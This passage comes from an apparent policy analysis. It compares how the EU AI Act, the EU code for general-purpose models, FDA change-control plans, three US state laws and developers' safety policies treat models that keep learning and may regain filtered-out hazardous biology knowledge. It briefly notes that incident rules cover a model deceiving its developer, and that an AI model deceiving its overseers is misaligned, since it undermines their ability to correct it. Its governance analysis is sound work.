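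The exemption is less clear for a system that learns from whatever its users write. The provider can decide in advance how the system will learn and which test scores are acceptable, but not what users will teach it. A plan that fixed only the training method would do little to stop removed knowledge from returning, so the limits on test scores would matter most. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

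Article 15's clause on feedback loops requires providers of systems that keep learning to design them to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such loops. This fits the case where users repeat a model's false claim and the developer then trains on what they wrote. The clause is a poor fit for the reacquisition of removed knowledge, because a virologist who teaches a model something true and dangerous is not returning a biased output to it.

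None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Even then, a general chatbot will not be high-risk merely because it contains dangerous biological knowledge.

### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray (2024) describe the final guidance on these plans, which the FDA issued in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

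*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a predetermined change control plan. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the scores a new version must reach and how users will receive it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. A version that misses the required scores can't be released under the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

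One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides nurses and other people without specialist training as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA singled out the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. A plan for a device like this might allow retraining on images from a new ultrasound probe, provided that at least 90% of the images in a fixed test remain good enough for a diagnosis. (The 90% is an invented figure.)

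Much of this could apply to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. The developer would state which data it will train on, how it will screen that data and how often it will update the model. It would also set a maximum score on a hazardous-knowledge test and commit to returning to an earlier version if a new one exceeds it. For the impact assessment, it would use results from the durability test described earlier. Someone outside the company would review the whole plan before release, when problems are still easy to fix.

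A test can establish less about a chatbot than about an ultrasound device. The device has one narrow use, and specialists can judge whether an image is good enough. A chatbot's evaluators have to show that removed knowledge is absent across a whole subject, which a low score alone can't establish. The device's manufacturer also normally chooses and labels the training data, while a chatbot that learns from its users trains on whatever they write. A plan for a chatbot would therefore need to include a test for relearning as well as a test of answers, and to limit the total change since release as well as the change in each update.

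### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate their models and reduce any "systemic risk", which includes the risk of a model helping people develop or use biological weapons.

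The Commission's guidelines treat the original provider differently from other companies that modify the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer that updates its model every week therefore doesn't become the provider of a new model each time, but its duties continue after release.

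According to Freshfields, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes that it does when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional cases, and that their duties will then be limited to the modification.

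Computing is a poor measure of whether removed knowledge has returned. The vaccine company in the earlier example trains its own copy of a model on 20 million tokens a day. At about six operations per weight per token, 30 days of this on a model with 100 billion weights takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁸ = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ is about 9,000 times as much, so the company would need some 760 years to reach it at this rate. Yet its model would have trained on 300 million relevant tokens, the whole *Deep Ignorance* budget, in the first month. The threshold sensibly spares small companies paperwork, but a customer whose copy has learned the removed material will almost never reach it.

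The most specific rules about retesting are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must write a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined, for example by further training that materially changes what the model can do, or by access to new tools. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model.

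Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The code therefore covers both sudden and slow changes. Its weak point is the word "materially", because a company can't know whether an update has materially changed the model's knowledge of biology without testing it, and the code doesn't specify a test for every update.

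### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the largest models, and the laws use nearly identical wording about modified versions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

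All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Updates alone can therefore bring a model under these laws, but slowly. A model with 100 billion weights that starts 1% short of the threshold and trains on 7 billion tokens a week would take more than four years to reach it.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or define "substantially modified". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes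 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law doesn't define it either.

Large developers have to decide for themselves which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it makes that decision. One company could treat a five-point rise on a hazardous-knowledge test as substantial while another counts only changes in the model's name, and the wording of the requirement does not clearly rule out either approach.

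A company that has written a framework has to follow it. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. California has a similar penalty. These penalties give companies a reason to keep their triggers vague, because precise ones are easier to violate.

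Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and describes any material deviations. Such an audit could reveal that a company ignored its own trigger, but it would be less likely to reveal that the trigger was badly chosen.

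Regaining dangerous knowledge does not by itself count as a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report. The definitions mostly require either actual harm, such as death or injury from stolen weights, or that the model deceive its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. All three laws also exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that has relearned published virology. The argument would be weaker if the model combined many papers into expert guidance that nobody had published.

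The laws also have few provisions on changes made by others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which New York's governor said that a developer reporting an incident could explain the limits of what it knew if an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The incident-reporting section of the amended text has no such provision, though another section leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

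### What the companies have promised

Companies' voluntary policies once had more definite triggers for retesting. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods) or six months of improvements from later training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

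Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

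That comparison could miss the return of removed knowledge. Suppose Anthropic had already analysed a strong model trained on unfiltered biology data, and a weaker, filtered model then learned the missing biology from its users. The weaker model would be more dangerous than before, but probably not significantly more capable than every model already analysed. The next Risk Report should still cover it. The policy also commits Anthropic to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes. This commitment might apply if a report had listed data filtering as a safeguard and the filtering no longer worked. The policy does not specifically address continual updating or how long removed knowledge stays removed.

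Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, so its voluntary policy doesn't set the company's legal trigger. OpenAI similarly uses separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the EU code, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing severe risks.

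The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to covering continual learning. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by OpenAI's existing safeguards. Its examples include "incremental updates" with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model. But OpenAI would first have to notice the unexpected gain. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A filtered model that had learned hazardous biology would fit that description, but someone would have to test its knowledge of biology to find out.

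### One model, updated every week

Suppose a US company with revenue of several billion dollars offers a chatbot in Europe and all three states. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and has signed the EU code. Every week it trains the model on 7 billion tokens of user conversations and releases the updated version. As in the earlier example, the model scores 26% on a hazardous-knowledge test at release and gains one percentage point a week, against a limit of 40%. Its other abilities stay the same.

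The last three rows of the table show what would follow if the company had adopted each developer's voluntary policy.

| Rule | Before a weekly release | At fixed times | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Nothing, since the duties have not started and a general chatbot is not normally high-risk | Nothing | – |
| FDA | Nothing, unless the company sells the chatbot as a medical device | Nothing | – |
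| EU code for general-purpose models | A new assessment, if the change is material | An updated report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The company |
| California | A published report, if the change is substantial | No retest of the public model | The company, in its framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same as in California | No retest of the public model | The company, in its framework |
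| Illinois | The same as in California | An audit of compliance every year from 2028 | The company |
| Anthropic's policy | A separate analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than all those analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months | The company |
| OpenAI's policy (2025) | An evaluation, if the gain is unexpectedly significant | No fixed interval for updates | The company |
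| Google DeepMind's policy (2025) | A risk assessment, if there are meaningful new capabilities | No fixed interval for updates | The company |

None of these rules clearly requires a biology test before each weekly release. The firmest requirement is the code's six-month update, which the company can't skip by claiming that nothing has changed, because the model has changed. By then the company has released 26 versions. If it waits until then to run the test, the model scores 52%, which means it passed the limit about three months earlier.

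A three-month interval doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In week 13 the score is 39%, so the company could truthfully report that the model was still acceptable, but two weeks later it would be over the limit. A Risk Report published in week 13 could also describe the model as it was four versions earlier, at 35%.

Whether the change ever becomes "substantial" depends on which earlier version the company compares the current model with. The state laws refer to a modified version of "an existing frontier model" without specifying whether that means last week's model or the one in the last published report. A company that always compared against last week's model would see a rise of one point each time and might never publish another report.

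The company's legal position changes once it knows that the score has passed 40%. If its report under the EU code relied on filtering to explain why the biological risk was acceptable, it has to update the report because that explanation no longer holds. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception should protect what the company published at release, but it would be harder to rely on if the company kept telling the public that the model lacked this knowledge. The company learns the score only if it runs the test, so it can stay in the easier legal position for longer by not testing.

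The result would be different if the model learned through search or stored notes while its weights stayed the same. The EU code lists access to new tools as an example of a material change, so adding a search engine could require a new assessment before release. The state laws refer to a modified version of the model, and it is unclear whether that includes a model with unchanged weights that gains a new tool or a growing folder of notes.

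The company could use its own framework to remove much of this uncertainty. It could commit to comparing every version with the last one it fully assessed, running a short biology test before each release, and publishing a new report after a rise of, say, five points. In this example, it would publish its first new report in week 5, nine weeks before the model reached the limit. The state laws already allow such commitments, and New York could fine the company for breaking them.
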